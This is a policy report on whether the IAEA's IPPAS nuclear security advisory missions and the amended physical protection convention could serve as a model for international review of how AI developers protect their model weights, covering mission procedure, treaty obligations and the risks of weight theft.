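# IAEA nuclear security advisory missions as a model for international review of AI developers' security

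## What are the IAEA's nuclear security missions, and why compare AI developers with nuclear sites?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, runs the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). A state can invite an IPPAS team of foreign specialists to review how it protects nuclear material from theft and nuclear sites from sabotage. The team compares the state's practice with international agreements and IAEA guidance, and suggests improvements. It reaches its conclusions by consensus and records them in a report that the IAEA treats as highly confidential, according to the programme's web page, *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*.

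The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) state that a mission, the agency's word for one such visit, is "not a regulatory inspection or an audit against set codes and standards". The agency expects its experts to pass judgement, but the host government decides which sensitive information they receive, and its authorities decide afterwards whether to follow any of the advice in the report. A team may never learn how long a site's barriers would delay an intruder, or read the design basis threat, which is the state's description of the attackers that a site must be able to resist. The experts therefore review how a country tests its defences, and may be unable to judge whether those defences would hold.

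Bulgaria and Slovenia hosted the first missions in 1996, and Zambia hosted the hundredth in 2023. More than 60 countries have taken part, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025).

The programme is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because the companies that build the most capable AI models also hold files worth stealing, the ones that make up the models. No international body reviews how well the companies guard those files. IPPAS is one of the few working examples of foreigners reviewing security arrangements that a government would rather keep secret.

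### Missions and safeguards

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's safeguards, which are separate from its security missions. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, defines safeguards as the technical measures by which the agency independently verifies that a state's declarations about its nuclear material are correct and complete. Their purpose is to find out whether a state is diverting material to weapons. The word causes some confusion because American officials have also used it loosely for guards, locks and accounting in the United States.

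Safeguards rest on binding agreements between the IAEA and each state, most of them concluded under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Under these agreements, the agency must verify that the material is present, and the state must report any loss it knows of or suspects, according to the IAEA's *Measures Against Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Sources* (1996). By the IAEA's count, 191 states had agreements in force on 30 June 2025. An IPPAS mission has no comparable legal basis. It starts with a letter from a government, and the government and the agency agree on what the team will look at.

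This difference arises because safeguards and physical protection address different threats. A safeguards inspector checks whether the state itself is hiding a weapons programme, so the inspector's rights cannot depend on the state's goodwill. In physical protection, the threat is a thief or saboteur, and the state is the defender. Foreign advisers can help the state, but any of them who learns where the guards stand could also leak that information. Voluntary, confidential advice is a reasonable way to manage that risk, though it would be a poor way to catch a government that cheats.

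Safeguards are also a much larger operation than IPPAS missions. In 2025 the IAEA conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It completed five IPPAS missions between July 2024 and June 2025, according to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2016) gives an average of 3.6 missions a year from 1996 to 2016.

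The raw counts exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a mission is a bigger undertaking than a single verification. Nilsson and colleagues say a mission normally takes five to nine experts two weeks, so five missions take between 350 and 630 expert-days. Safeguards inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, the agency's head of safeguards told the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, which is still more than twenty times as many. Inspectors also visit more often. The IAEA reports that in 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 verifications at just over 1,300 facilities and other locations, whereas five missions a year, shared among 60 countries, would reach each country about once every twelve years.

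A binding agreement does not guarantee that inspectors get access. In his June statement to the agency's board, the Director General of the IAEA (2026) reported that his staff had stopped all field verification in Iran in February because of the military conflict there, and had since managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. The agreement does create an obligation that the agency can cite when access fails, whereas states have no obligation to invite an IPPAS mission.

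### Why states kept security to themselves

Governments have insisted from the start that protecting nuclear sites is their responsibility alone, and the IAEA accepts this. Its *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* describes nuclear security as "inseparably linked with general and specific national security concerns", and its 2025 report repeats that responsibility within a state "rests entirely with that State". Taking part in the advisory programme is therefore voluntary, as Soo Hoo explains in *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*, a conference paper from the American laboratory Sandia.

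International law at the time also left the protection of nuclear material within a country to that state. When the service began, the main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, had 54 parties and set levels of protection only for civil material in international transport. The IAEA noted in 1996 that the treaty did not require protection for material in domestic use, storage or transport. An amendment in force since 2016 extended the treaty to these. The agency added that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to modernise national regulation itself.

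Smuggling changed attitudes. In the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union broke up, there were more and more reports of people trying to sell nuclear and other radioactive material. The IAEA counted 39 incidents in open sources in 1993, 25 in 1994 and 6 in the first half of 1995, according to its *Measures Against Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Sources* (1995). Most of the sellers had small quantities of material that nobody could turn into a weapon, but several cases involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

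In September 1994 the IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states sit, adopted the resolution *Measures Against Illicit Trafficking in Nuclear Material* (1994). It asked the Director General for proposals, including on physical protection, and confirmed that national governments held the main responsibility. Government experts from 46 states met in Vienna that November and reached a similar position. The Director General then argued to the agency's board that trafficking had to be tackled at its source, because smugglers can only sell material that has not been properly protected.

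In March 1995 the IAEA's board told the agency to go ahead with a programme of work that included a service to send international experts, "only upon request", to review a country's regulation of physical protection or the arrangements at a particular site. Consultants worked out the concept in October 1995, and the agency announced the service in April 1996. By August 1996 one state had asked for a mission. The missions were a small expense, part of new anti-trafficking work that the agency estimated would cost about $1.3 million in total for 1995 and $1.7 million for 1996. It relied on voluntary contributions for much of that money.

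So the service came out of a compromise. Governments recognized that weak security in one country could cause an emergency in another, but they were not prepared to give outsiders the right to inspect their own security.

### Model weights and what a thief gains

In AI, the equivalent of nuclear material is a model's weights, the many numerical values that training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights of a large model embody nearly everything its developer has spent on data, computing power and research. The most thorough public study of how to protect them is by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

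A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. Even in 2024, the computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

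The theft also removes the developer's control. While the weights stay on a company's own servers, the company can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines, and whoever holds the copy can train it further until it stops refusing the requests it was trained to refuse. RAND calls abuse of a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible". No one can recall a copy once it has spread. RAND counted at least one such leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

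All of this applies only to models whose developers keep the weights private. Some companies publish their weights for anyone to download, and after that there is no point in guarding particular copies.

Governments have reason to care how well companies in other countries protect their model weights. This is an inference, since the RAND study deals with the companies' own defences. The dangers RAND mentions, in cybersecurity and biotechnology, are not confined to the country where a model was trained. A criminal group that steals weights from a Californian company can use them against hospitals in Portugal. A government that steals them quickly gains what its rivals spent years building, and its neighbours have to live with the result. The reasoning is the same as in 1994: the state with the weak defences does not bear all the harm from a theft, and may not even bear most of it.

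### How far the comparison holds

AI developers resemble nuclear operators in some respects. The dangerous assets are concentrated in both fields. Hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium are in 22 countries, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), and a handful of companies, based mostly in the United States and China, develop the most capable AI models. One successful theft could do great harm in either field. Both also have good reason for secrecy. RAND accepts that AI companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, much as governments withhold details of their nuclear sites. And for the most part, only the state where a developer operates can compel it to improve its security.

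The first difference is that theft of a model's weights can be harder to detect than theft of nuclear material. If somebody takes a kilogram of plutonium, a country with proper accounts will sooner or later find that it is missing. The IAEA can also collect figures on nuclear losses and seizures. Thirty-four states reported 236 incidents to its trafficking database in 2025, a total increased by late reports of older cases, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not know that it has anything to report. However, the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and RAND points out that this makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or stop than it would be with a small file.

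Nuclear thieves have to get close to the material, often while it is on a lorry, whereas someone stealing model weights can work through a network from another continent. Bribed or planted employees are a danger in both fields. IPPAS has partly adapted to computers, and since 2014 a host has been able to request a separate computer security review. But an operator can leave plutonium in a vault for years, while an AI company earns money from its weights only when customers can reach the model at any hour, which limits how far it can cut the weights off from the outside world.

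The likely attackers also differ, and this is where the nuclear model fits AI developers least well. A nuclear site's defences are mainly meant to stop terrorists, criminals and disloyal staff, and almost no government wants those people to succeed in a neighbouring country. The most capable potential thieves of AI model weights are governments, and the highest of RAND's five levels of protection is meant for high-priority operations by nation-states. An international team reviewing an AI company could therefore include citizens of a country whose intelligence service wants the weights. IPPAS teams have faced a milder form of this problem for thirty years.

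Like AI developers, many nuclear plants are privately run, but they operate under licence from a national regulator, and the state invites the mission and receives the report. AI companies have largely assessed the threat and planned their security themselves. RAND considers this a weakness when one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company. It also leaves open whether the company or its government would host a review.

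An AI version of IPPAS would need a willing host, qualified experts and an agreed standard to measure against. That would be much easier to arrange than an AI version of IAEA safeguards, which would need a treaty and inspectors with a right of entry. Its value would depend on what a voluntary, confidential review can achieve when nobody can enforce its findings.

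## What does the amended nuclear security convention require of states?

IPPAS teams measure a country against IAEA guidance, which is advice, and against the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which binds every state that has joined it. The amended convention (A/CPPNM) is the only binding international agreement that requires countries to protect their civil nuclear material and sites from theft and sabotage, according to *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research and advocacy group.

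### From shipments to whole countries

Negotiators finished the original convention in October 1979, and it came into force in February 1987. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the text. Each party had to provide set levels of protection for international shipments of nuclear material on its territory or aboard its ships and aircraft. It could export nuclear material only with assurances that the shipment would have the same protection in transit. The articles on recovering stolen material and prosecuting thieves also covered material inside a country, but Article 2 preserved each state's sovereign rights over how it guarded its own stores.

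NTI traces this limit to the negotiations, in which states argued that physical protection was a domestic matter. Thirty-five parties met in Vienna in 1992 to review the convention and unanimously supported it. NTI attributes the later push for a wider treaty to fear of large-scale terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July 2005 a diplomatic conference adopted the amendment, which covered nuclear facilities as well as material.

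The amendment then took almost eleven years to enter into force. Under Article 20 of the convention, two-thirds of the parties had to ratify it before it could take effect for any of them, so the number of ratifications required rose as more states joined the original treaty. With the 54 parties of 1996, 36 ratifications would have been enough, but by 2016 the amendment needed 102.

The amendment also added crimes that each party had to write into its own law, such as smuggling nuclear material across a border and sabotaging a nuclear site. The United States ratified the amendment on 31 July 2015, ten years after the conference, once Congress had passed the required legislation.

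Money seems to have been a smaller obstacle. In a survey of parties by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022), three-quarters of respondents said that joining the amendment had not raised their national authority's budget. Three states had needed funds for new staff and one for consultants. Because the survey covered only parties, it would not include any state that stayed out because of the cost.

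Heads of government made the final push to bring the amendment into force. They met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, and in Seoul in 2012 they set a goal of entry into force by 2014, which they missed. By NTI's count, nine states ratified in 2012, ten in 2013 and only five in 2014, and the total stood at 90 at the end of 2015. Twelve more ratified in early 2016, eleven of them in the four weeks up to 8 April, around the date of the last summit. The amendment took effect on 8 May. Neakrase (2026), in *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, credits the summits with speeding up ratification, and the timing of the ratifications supports her view.

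### The duty to run a protection system

The amendment's central provision, Article 2A, requires each party to set up and maintain an "appropriate physical protection regime" for the civil nuclear material and facilities under its jurisdiction (Canada Treaty Series, *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2023). The regime must protect material against theft, and both material and facilities against sabotage. It must also provide for finding and recovering stolen material, and for limiting the radiological harm if sabotage succeeds.

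Article 2A requires each state to have laws and regulations on physical protection and to establish or designate a competent authority to put them into effect. The state must also take "other appropriate measures", which the article does not list.

The parties attached twelve Fundamental Principles to these duties:

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| A. Responsibility of the state | Protection within a country is entirely that state's responsibility |
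| B. International transport | A state remains responsible for a shipment until another state properly takes over |
| C. Legal framework | National rules, licensing, inspections and effective sanctions |
| D. Competent authority | A regulator with enough powers, skill and money, independent of bodies that promote nuclear energy |
| E. Licence holders | Operators and shippers have the prime responsibility for carrying out protection |
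| F. Security culture | Every organisation involved gives security due priority |
| G. Threat | Protection follows the state's current evaluation of the threat |
| H. Graded approach | Stricter requirements for more attractive material and worse consequences |
| I. Defence in depth | Several layers of protection that an attacker has to overcome |
| J. Quality assurance | Programmes to give confidence that protection meets the requirements |
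| K. Contingency plans | Plans for theft and sabotage, with exercises |
| L. Confidentiality | Rules to protect information whose release could weaken security |

A party must apply the principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", and most of them use the word "should" where the article itself uses "shall". The wording is loose because the same text has to suit France, with its dozens of reactors, and Saint Lucia, which has none. But it also gives governments plenty of room for argument. A country must have a competent authority, for example, but it could argue that making the authority independent is not practicable. NTI found in 2023 that eight of the 46 countries with nuclear facilities (it also counts Taiwan) had no independent regulator for their civil sites. Three of the eight held material usable in a weapon. NTI's count includes countries outside the treaty, so not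 every case is necessarily a breach.

Principle G gives the state even more discretion, because each government evaluates the threat for itself. One that expects only a few thieves with simple tools can build its defences to stop them and still comply. The state's own officials also carry out the inspections in Principle C.

### Grading the material

Annex II of the convention sorts nuclear material into three categories, with the material most useful to a bomb-maker in Category I. The table below gives the thresholds for plutonium and for highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more), which the annex measures by its content of the isotope uranium-235. The last column shows how Annex I requires states to store each category during an international shipment. The Centre for International Law's *1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2019) reproduces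 the text.

| Category | Unirradiated plutonium | Highly enriched uranium | Storage during international transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2 kg or more | 5 kg or more | As for Category II, with access only for vetted people and guards in close contact with response forces |
| II | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Constant surveillance, a physical barrier and a few controlled entrances |
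| III | Over 15 g, up to 500 g | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg | An area with controlled access |

States may place spent fuel one category lower while its radiation exceeds 1 gray an hour at one metre. The treaty doesn't explain this rule, but a thief who handled such fuel without shielding would soon fall ill.

Even after the amendment, the storage rules apply only to international transport. Inside a country, the state sets its own requirements, following the graded approach of Principle H. Three kilograms of plutonium waiting at a port for a ship abroad therefore come under specific treaty rules, which give way to general principles once the plutonium is in a laboratory vault. A state may leave material out of its regime if it "reasonably decides" that the quantity, attractiveness and likely consequences do not justify including it, though it should still manage that material prudently.

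Governments turn to the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection for practical detail. The preamble to the amended treaty refers to such recommendations as a source of guidance, but this does not make them binding. The IAEA says it held its first two meetings on revising the current edition in April and May 2025.

Article 2 excludes from the treaty any material that a state uses or keeps for military purposes, and any facility that contains it. In the preamble the parties recorded their understanding that such material receives "stringent physical protection", but the treaty does not require them to provide it. The exclusion covers nuclear-armed states' warheads and the plutonium and uranium they hold for weapons, which are some of the most attractive materials to a thief. Article 2 also leaves the conduct of armed forces in war to the law of armed conflict.

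### No inspections and no test

The convention does not provide for inspections, as NTI notes, and no article obliges a state to host an IPPAS mission. The closest provision is a new paragraph in Article 5, under which a party "may" consult other parties or the IAEA about the design and improvement of its national system. Under Article 6, a party can withhold any information that would jeopardise its security or the protection of its material.

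The treaty also contains no measure of performance. Its stated purpose is "effective physical protection", but no article defines "effective". It does not specify how long a site's barriers must delay an intruder or how quickly guards must respond. Under Principle K, licence holders and authorities should exercise their contingency plans, but the state does not have to report the results to anyone. A country could have a modern law, a well-staffed authority and a complete set of plans, and still fail to stop a competent attacker.

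Article 17 requires states that disagree about the treaty to negotiate first. If that fails, any party to the dispute can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. A state can opt out of arbitration and the court when it joins, and many have done so, including China, France, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The amendment did not change this article. Even a state that has not opted out is unlikely to face a case about weak security, because other states would need evidence of the weakness and the treaty gives them no way to get it.

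### Who has reported their laws

Article 14 sets out the convention's only routine reporting requirement. Each party must inform the depositary, the IAEA's Director General, of the laws and regulations that give effect to the convention, and the depositary passes this information on to the other parties.

Compliance is poor, although the duty is light. NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023) reports that 73 of the 131 parties to the amended convention had filed their laws and 58, or 44 per cent, had not. The number of filings had doubled since the end of 2019. Preparations for the first review conference probably helped, since Article 14 was on its agenda. States that do not file receive reminders but face no penalty. The IAEA's General Conference issued another reminder in September 2024, according to an IAEA submission to the United Nations.

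A country that has not submitted a report may still have nuclear security laws. A submitted report describes those laws but does not establish whether operators obey them.

### The conferences of 2022 and 2027

Under Article 16, the depositary had to convene one conference five years after the amendment came into force. Later conferences take place only if a majority of parties asks for one, and must be at least five years apart. The pandemic delayed the first conference from 2021 to the spring of 2022. It opened in Vienna a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The amendment had 129 parties at the time, and 106 of them sent representatives.

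The 106 participating parties, including Russia, agreed on a final text by consensus, which was an achievement that month given the dispute over Ukraine. *The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and its Amendment*, an account by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), records that Australia and a majority of other parties called on Russia to withdraw and allow Ukraine to re-establish its nuclear security. The agreed text does not mention Ukraine.

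In the IAEA's *Outcome Document* (2022), the parties concluded that the amended convention was adequate "in the light of the prevailing situation". They "encouraged" states to use IPPAS peer reviews and to share the good practices that missions identify, while protecting confidentiality. They used the stronger word "urged" for the filing of laws, which is a legal duty. *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the United States used the occasion to announce that it was requesting a mission.

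Delegations disagreed about how much the treaty covers. The Australians argued that physical protection now depends on computer security because cameras and electronic locks run on computers. According to Neakrase, some parties preferred a narrow reading. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, quotes the phrase "no need for broad interpretations" from one national statement. As a compromise, the final text describes physical protection as linked, "or, in many cases, interconnected", with computer security.

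The second conference will meet in Vienna from 5 to 9 April 2027. Neakrase wants parties to use it to catch up on their Article 14 reports and to make review conferences permanent, with each one setting the date of the next. She suggests governments could ask for an IPPAS mission in their national statements. She also proposes that parties treat the convention as "evergreen". The text names no particular weapon or method of attack, so in her view it already covers drones, cyberattacks and compromise by AI, and parties can keep it current without amending it. That is probably the only practical course, given the eleven-year wait for the last amendment. Case Lackner, in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection*, likewise found little interest in another amendment. Her proposals include regional consultations before the conference and money from the IAEA's regular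 budget, since voluntary contributions paid for most of the 2022 conference.

Neither Neakrase nor Case Lackner suggests that the conference should examine individual countries. Neakrase writes that its review of implementation "should not be a formal reporting or assessment exercise", and Case Lackner proposes that organisers of any regional sessions stress that they are not reviewing individual states. Article 16, under which the conference reviews "the implementation of this Convention", might permit such reviews, but governments evidently don't want them, so invited missions review individual countries instead.

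Consensus may also be harder to reach in 2027. At the IAEA's 2024 conference on nuclear security, governments failed for the first time to agree on a ministerial declaration, and Neakrase advises the parties to prepare for the same outcome.

Membership is growing slowly. The IAEA counted 165 parties to the convention on 15 May 2025, of which 138 had joined the amendment. Mongolia was the latest to join, in April. The other 27 are bound only by the original 1979 convention. Iran, which has a working power reactor, and Egypt, which is building its first, had joined neither version when they attended the 2022 conference as observers. According to Case Lackner, some governments outside the treaty have barely heard of it, and others see no point in joining because they have no nuclear material. Sometimes the nuclear regulator wants to join but lacks the support of parliament or the attorney general's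 office.

### What reviewers can do with the text

The convention is useful to a visiting team because the host has already agreed to it. If a country's nuclear regulator answers to the ministry that builds its reactors, for example, an adviser who objects can cite Principle D, which the host accepted when it joined. The host cannot then easily dismiss the objection as a foreign preference. Governments have not agreed on a comparable text for protecting AI model weights.

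A team can check the principles on law and the competent authority by reading the law and finding out whether the authority has inspectors and a budget. Principles G and I, on the threat and on layers of defence, are harder to check without sensitive details that a host may withhold.

Article 2A also ensures that a national authority exists to receive the advice. Where a state has followed Principles C and D, this authority licenses operators, inspects them and can punish them, so it can make a foreign expert's suggestion a licence condition.

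## How does a mission run, from request to final report?

The IAEA's 2014 guidelines, which replaced a 1999 edition and are still in its catalogue, set out what the host and the experts do at each stage. Most of the 233 pages contain questions for reviewers to ask and the treaty articles and guidance the questions are based on. Bangladesh hosted a mission under these guidelines from 30 November to 11 December 2025, while its first nuclear power plant was under construction.

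### Request and preparation

A government can begin by asking the agency for a briefing or a workshop. The IAEA's *National Workshop on the International Physical Protection Advisory Service* took place in Dhaka on 10 and 11 February 2025, almost ten months before the mission team arrived. The formal request is a short letter to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security that asks for a mission and names an official who will make the arrangements. The guidelines include a model letter. The agency acts only on a request from the appropriate level of a state's government, so the operator of a nuclear plant cannot request a mission itself.

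The IAEA then appoints one of its staff as technical officer to organise the mission, travel with the team and see the report through. The agency also picks a team leader from a member state, with the host's consent. Three to four months before the mission, the technical officer and the team leader go to the host country for a preparatory meeting with the regulator, other government bodies and the operators.

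At the preparatory meeting, participants decide which subjects the review team will cover, which sites it will visit and whom it will interview. They also agree on interpreters, a detailed timetable and rules for protecting the experts' notes. Because the host has to agree to the list of sites, it can exclude a weak one.

At least a month before the visit, the host sends the agency a package of documents in English. It covers the country's laws and regulations, the regulator's powers and staffing, and how the regulator licenses and inspects operators. The package contains only general, already public information about the sites themselves. The host can share anything sensitive only once the team is in the country.

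The agency also encourages hosts to assess themselves first, using the questions in the guidelines. Bayer, who has served on teams, led them and coordinated Australia's missions as an official of its nuclear security regulator, describes this stage in *IPPAS Missions*. Australia had never before compiled a comprehensive package on its own nuclear security, and he found the exercise "very instructive". He estimates that a mission occupies the host's coordinator for one to three years, which makes coordinating the heaviest job of all.

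The IAEA allows nine to twelve months from the formal request to the final report. Nilsson and colleagues, whose chart of the process also begins with the formal request, give up to a year and a half. The figures differ at least partly because the IAEA's is for the usual case and theirs is an upper limit.

Australia's missions took longer than either estimate. According to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission Report* (2013), the IAEA received the government's request for the first mission on 21 November 2011. The preparatory meeting followed in November 2012, and the team came a year later. Australia applied for its second mission in July 2015 and received the team at the end of October 2017. Australia may have chosen some of the delay, since Bayer mentions that it had committed to hosting its first mission in 2013. Nine to twelve months is a fair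 estimate for the work when everyone is ready, but a government may wait much longer for its report.

### Choosing the team

The technical officer proposes experts in consultation with the team leader, and the host receives a short career summary for each candidate. The agency invites the experts only after the host approves them. A team needs specialists in nuclear law, regulation, protection systems and armed response, plus others who know the type of site under review. The agency also tries to include people from countries that regulate security in different ways. Each expert must set aside about three weeks for preparation, the visit and the report.

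Many of the experts are inspectors in their own countries. In 2016 Nilsson and colleagues found no clear criteria for experts' qualifications and no certification system. The agency has since begun offering workshops for future team members, and Bayer says the agency likes to mix newcomers with people who have served before. The whole team usually meets for the first time when the mission starts.

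Richard Peake, a superintending inspector at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, led the eight-member Bangladesh team. Nuclear Engineering International lists the others as an IAEA official and experts from Australia, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States. The Russian was Dmitry Bokov, who runs the special security department at Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator (Rostechnadzor, 2025). Russian and American experts therefore worked on the same confidential report almost four years into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

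This is good evidence that rival governments can cooperate on a review, but the circumstances were favourable. The team was examining a third country's security, so neither Russia nor the United States had to open its own sites. A Russian state company is also building the Rooppur power plant's reactors to a Russian design, so Russia presumably already knew a lot about the plant. The guidelines' rules for forming a team do not exclude experts from the country that supplied the reactor, though the host can object to them.

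The host has to decide early whether it trusts each expert, because the guidelines require the same level of trust for all team members during a mission. So it seems that Bangladesh could not have shown a document to the British leader and withheld it from the Russian member. A host that distrusts one expert can refuse that person before the invitation goes out, or withhold the document from the entire team.

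### The five modules

The guidelines divide the work into five modules, and the host chooses among them:

- **National review.** The laws, the regulator, the licensing of operators, the assessment of threats, and cooperation with the police, customs and intelligence services.
- **Nuclear facility review.** The protection of a particular site, including its security plan, staff vetting, alarms, barriers and guards.
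- **Transport review.** The protection of nuclear material on the move.
- **Radioactive material.** The security of sources such as those in hospitals and industry. It includes its own national and transport reviews, so that a country without nuclear material can use it alone.
- **Information and computer security.** The protection of sensitive information and of the computers on which physical protection depends.

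The IAEA recommends starting with the national review. A country with a full nuclear programme can ask for all five modules, in one mission or several. Bangladesh's mission covered the national system, nuclear sites, transport and computer security.

For each topic, the guidelines give reviewers an objective, the international texts that apply, a list of documents to request and sample questions. Reviewers are supposed to use the questions to start a discussion, and the agency warns against treating them as a yes/no checklist. In a facility review, for instance, reviewers examine how the site identifies the places a saboteur would attack, whether it tests its equipment and whether the annual budget pays for security.

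A sixth module, on nuclear material accounting and control, has been in development for some time, and Australia piloted it in 2017. The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Follow-up Mission Report* (2017) shows that the pilot covered records, stocktaking, measurements, movements of material and the investigation of irregularities. Good accounting helps protect against employees with authorized access, because it can reveal that material is missing. Bayer already counts accounting among the modules, but Tafili's article *Beyond Physical Protection*, published in the IAEA's magazine in 2023, still gave the number as five, as does the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

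### What the computer security module examines

According to Tafili, the IAEA added computer security to the scope of the missions in 2012, and it became a separate module two years later. Twenty-two countries had asked for it by June 2023.

The guidelines describe three kinds of attack: stealing information to plan a later crime, disabling computers crucial to safety or security, and combining a computer attack with a physical break-in. The module concentrates on computers that support physical protection or hold sensitive nuclear information. The agency notes that the module "is not intended to be a comprehensive review of the facility's computer security".

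At the national level, reviewers ask whether the state has laws and a strategy for protecting this information, whether the design basis threat includes computer attacks, and how the government passes warnings to operators. They look at whether the regulator sets computer security requirements, whether its inspectors are trained to check them, and whether its own computers are secure. They also ask about exercises, how attacks are reported, and the national team that would help a site during an attack.

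The systems of interest at a site include intrusion alarms, cameras, electronic locks, the staff badge database, nuclear material accounts and guards' training records. Reviewers first consider four general matters: how the site manages risk, whether it gives the most important systems the strongest protection, how seriously staff take security, and how it trains employees and withdraws their access when they leave. The module then covers ten specific areas.

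| Area | Examples of what reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Policy | Does management review the written policy, and does it document exceptions? |
| Management | How large is the computer security team, and how does it work with the people in charge of physical protection? |
| Equipment | Who keeps the inventory of computers and software, and does it match what is on site? |
| Physical surroundings | Who can enter the rooms that house the systems, and how does the site dispose of old equipment? |
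| Operations | How does the site fix known weaknesses, control portable devices and test its defences? |
| Access | Which systems can people reach remotely, and who holds the encryption keys? |
| Purchasing and development | How do suppliers guard against flawed or malicious software, and what tests does the site run before using it? |
| Detection | Who looks for hidden intrusions, and does the site stage simulated attacks? |
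| Incidents | When does the site tell the regulator, and how do the computer and physical security teams respond together? |
| Continuity | How often does the site back up its systems, and has it practised restoring them? |

Few of these questions are specific to nuclear sites, and an AI developer could answer most of them. But they are about the site's own practices. For example, reviewers ask whether the site has hired people to try to break into its network, and they may read the results. The guidelines do not provide for the team to attempt a break-in itself.

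The computer security module can still produce a large share of a mission's findings. In Australia in 2017, it accounted for 11 of the 24. That mission was a follow-up, though, so it is not typical. An earlier team had already reviewed much of the other areas.

### Two weeks in the country

A standard visit lasts ten working days. In Bayer's account, the team first meets on a Sunday evening and has a finished draft on the Friday morning of the second week. The dates of the Bangladesh mission also allow for ten working days, as the working week there runs from Sunday to Thursday. The team spends the first four or five days on presentations, interviews and site visits, and most of the remaining time writing.

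The experts gather information from documents, interviews and their own observations. In Australia in 2013, they interviewed senior staff from two regulators, the federal police, and the domestic and signals intelligence agencies, among others. The Bangladesh team met officials from the science ministry, the regulator, the atomic energy commission, the company that will run the Rooppur power plant and, according to Rostechnadzor, the army. The team also visited Rooppur and a research reactor.

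The guidelines call the interviews "possibly the most important part" of a mission and say they should not resemble an interrogation. If the host agrees, experts on site can accompany the regulator on an inspection or watch guards carry out an exercise.

A national inspector can demand proof from an operator at home but, according to Bayer, should take the host's word when serving on a mission. The guidelines are slightly more demanding, since they call for interviews to "support, confirm or refute" what the experts have observed. Comparing sources in this way can reveal problems without anyone accusing the host of lying. The 2013 team in Australia, for example, noticed that the operator had recently updated many of its security documents but the regulator had not yet seen them.

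At the end of each day, the experts meet to compare findings and decide what else they need to know. Each writes notes on an assigned part of the report, and all the others review them. Bayer recalls that discussions were "robust", partly because experts interpreted the same IAEA text differently and partly because they grew attached to their own findings. The leader has to bring them to a consensus. The experts work in English, a second language for many, and often work late in the second week.

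### What a team may be unable to judge

The guidelines acknowledge that a team "may not have either the time or access" to assess whether a site's protection system is effective. This is a serious limit. Suppose that, after the first alarm, the remaining barriers would delay an intruder for eight minutes, but the guards would need ten to arrive. The intruder would get through even if the site's paperwork were good. Reviewers can't tell whether the guards would arrive in time without knowing both figures, and a host may withhold both.

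The design basis threat poses a similar problem. The IAEA tells its experts that they can establish that the state drew it up systematically without knowing its contents in detail. A team that saw only the process would have no grounds to object if the state had underestimated its enemies.

A team can still recommend better ways for the host to evaluate its own systems. Nilsson and colleagues go further, writing that a facility review assesses the effectiveness of the protection system as a whole. That may be true where a host is very open, but the guidelines don't guarantee it. According to the guidelines, a team can be more thorough if the host releases sensitive information.

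A visiting team can see some weaknesses without access to secret figures. At the main Australian nuclear site, the 2013 team found that some routes were much better protected than others. An intruder would choose a less protected route, and an experienced visitor can point this out without knowing how quickly the guards respond.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The team sorts its findings into three types, mainly by the texts that support them. The IAEA publishes its security guidance in four tiers. The Fundamentals set out the aims of a national system, and the Recommendations describe what states should do to achieve them. The two lower tiers, the Implementing Guides and the Technical Guidance, cover methods.

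A recommendation is an improvement the host should make. It must be based on the convention and its amendment, on the two upper tiers of guidance, or on the security provisions of a voluntary international code of conduct for radioactive sources. In 2017 the team recommended that Australia establish a national register of radioactive sources, which states should keep under the code.

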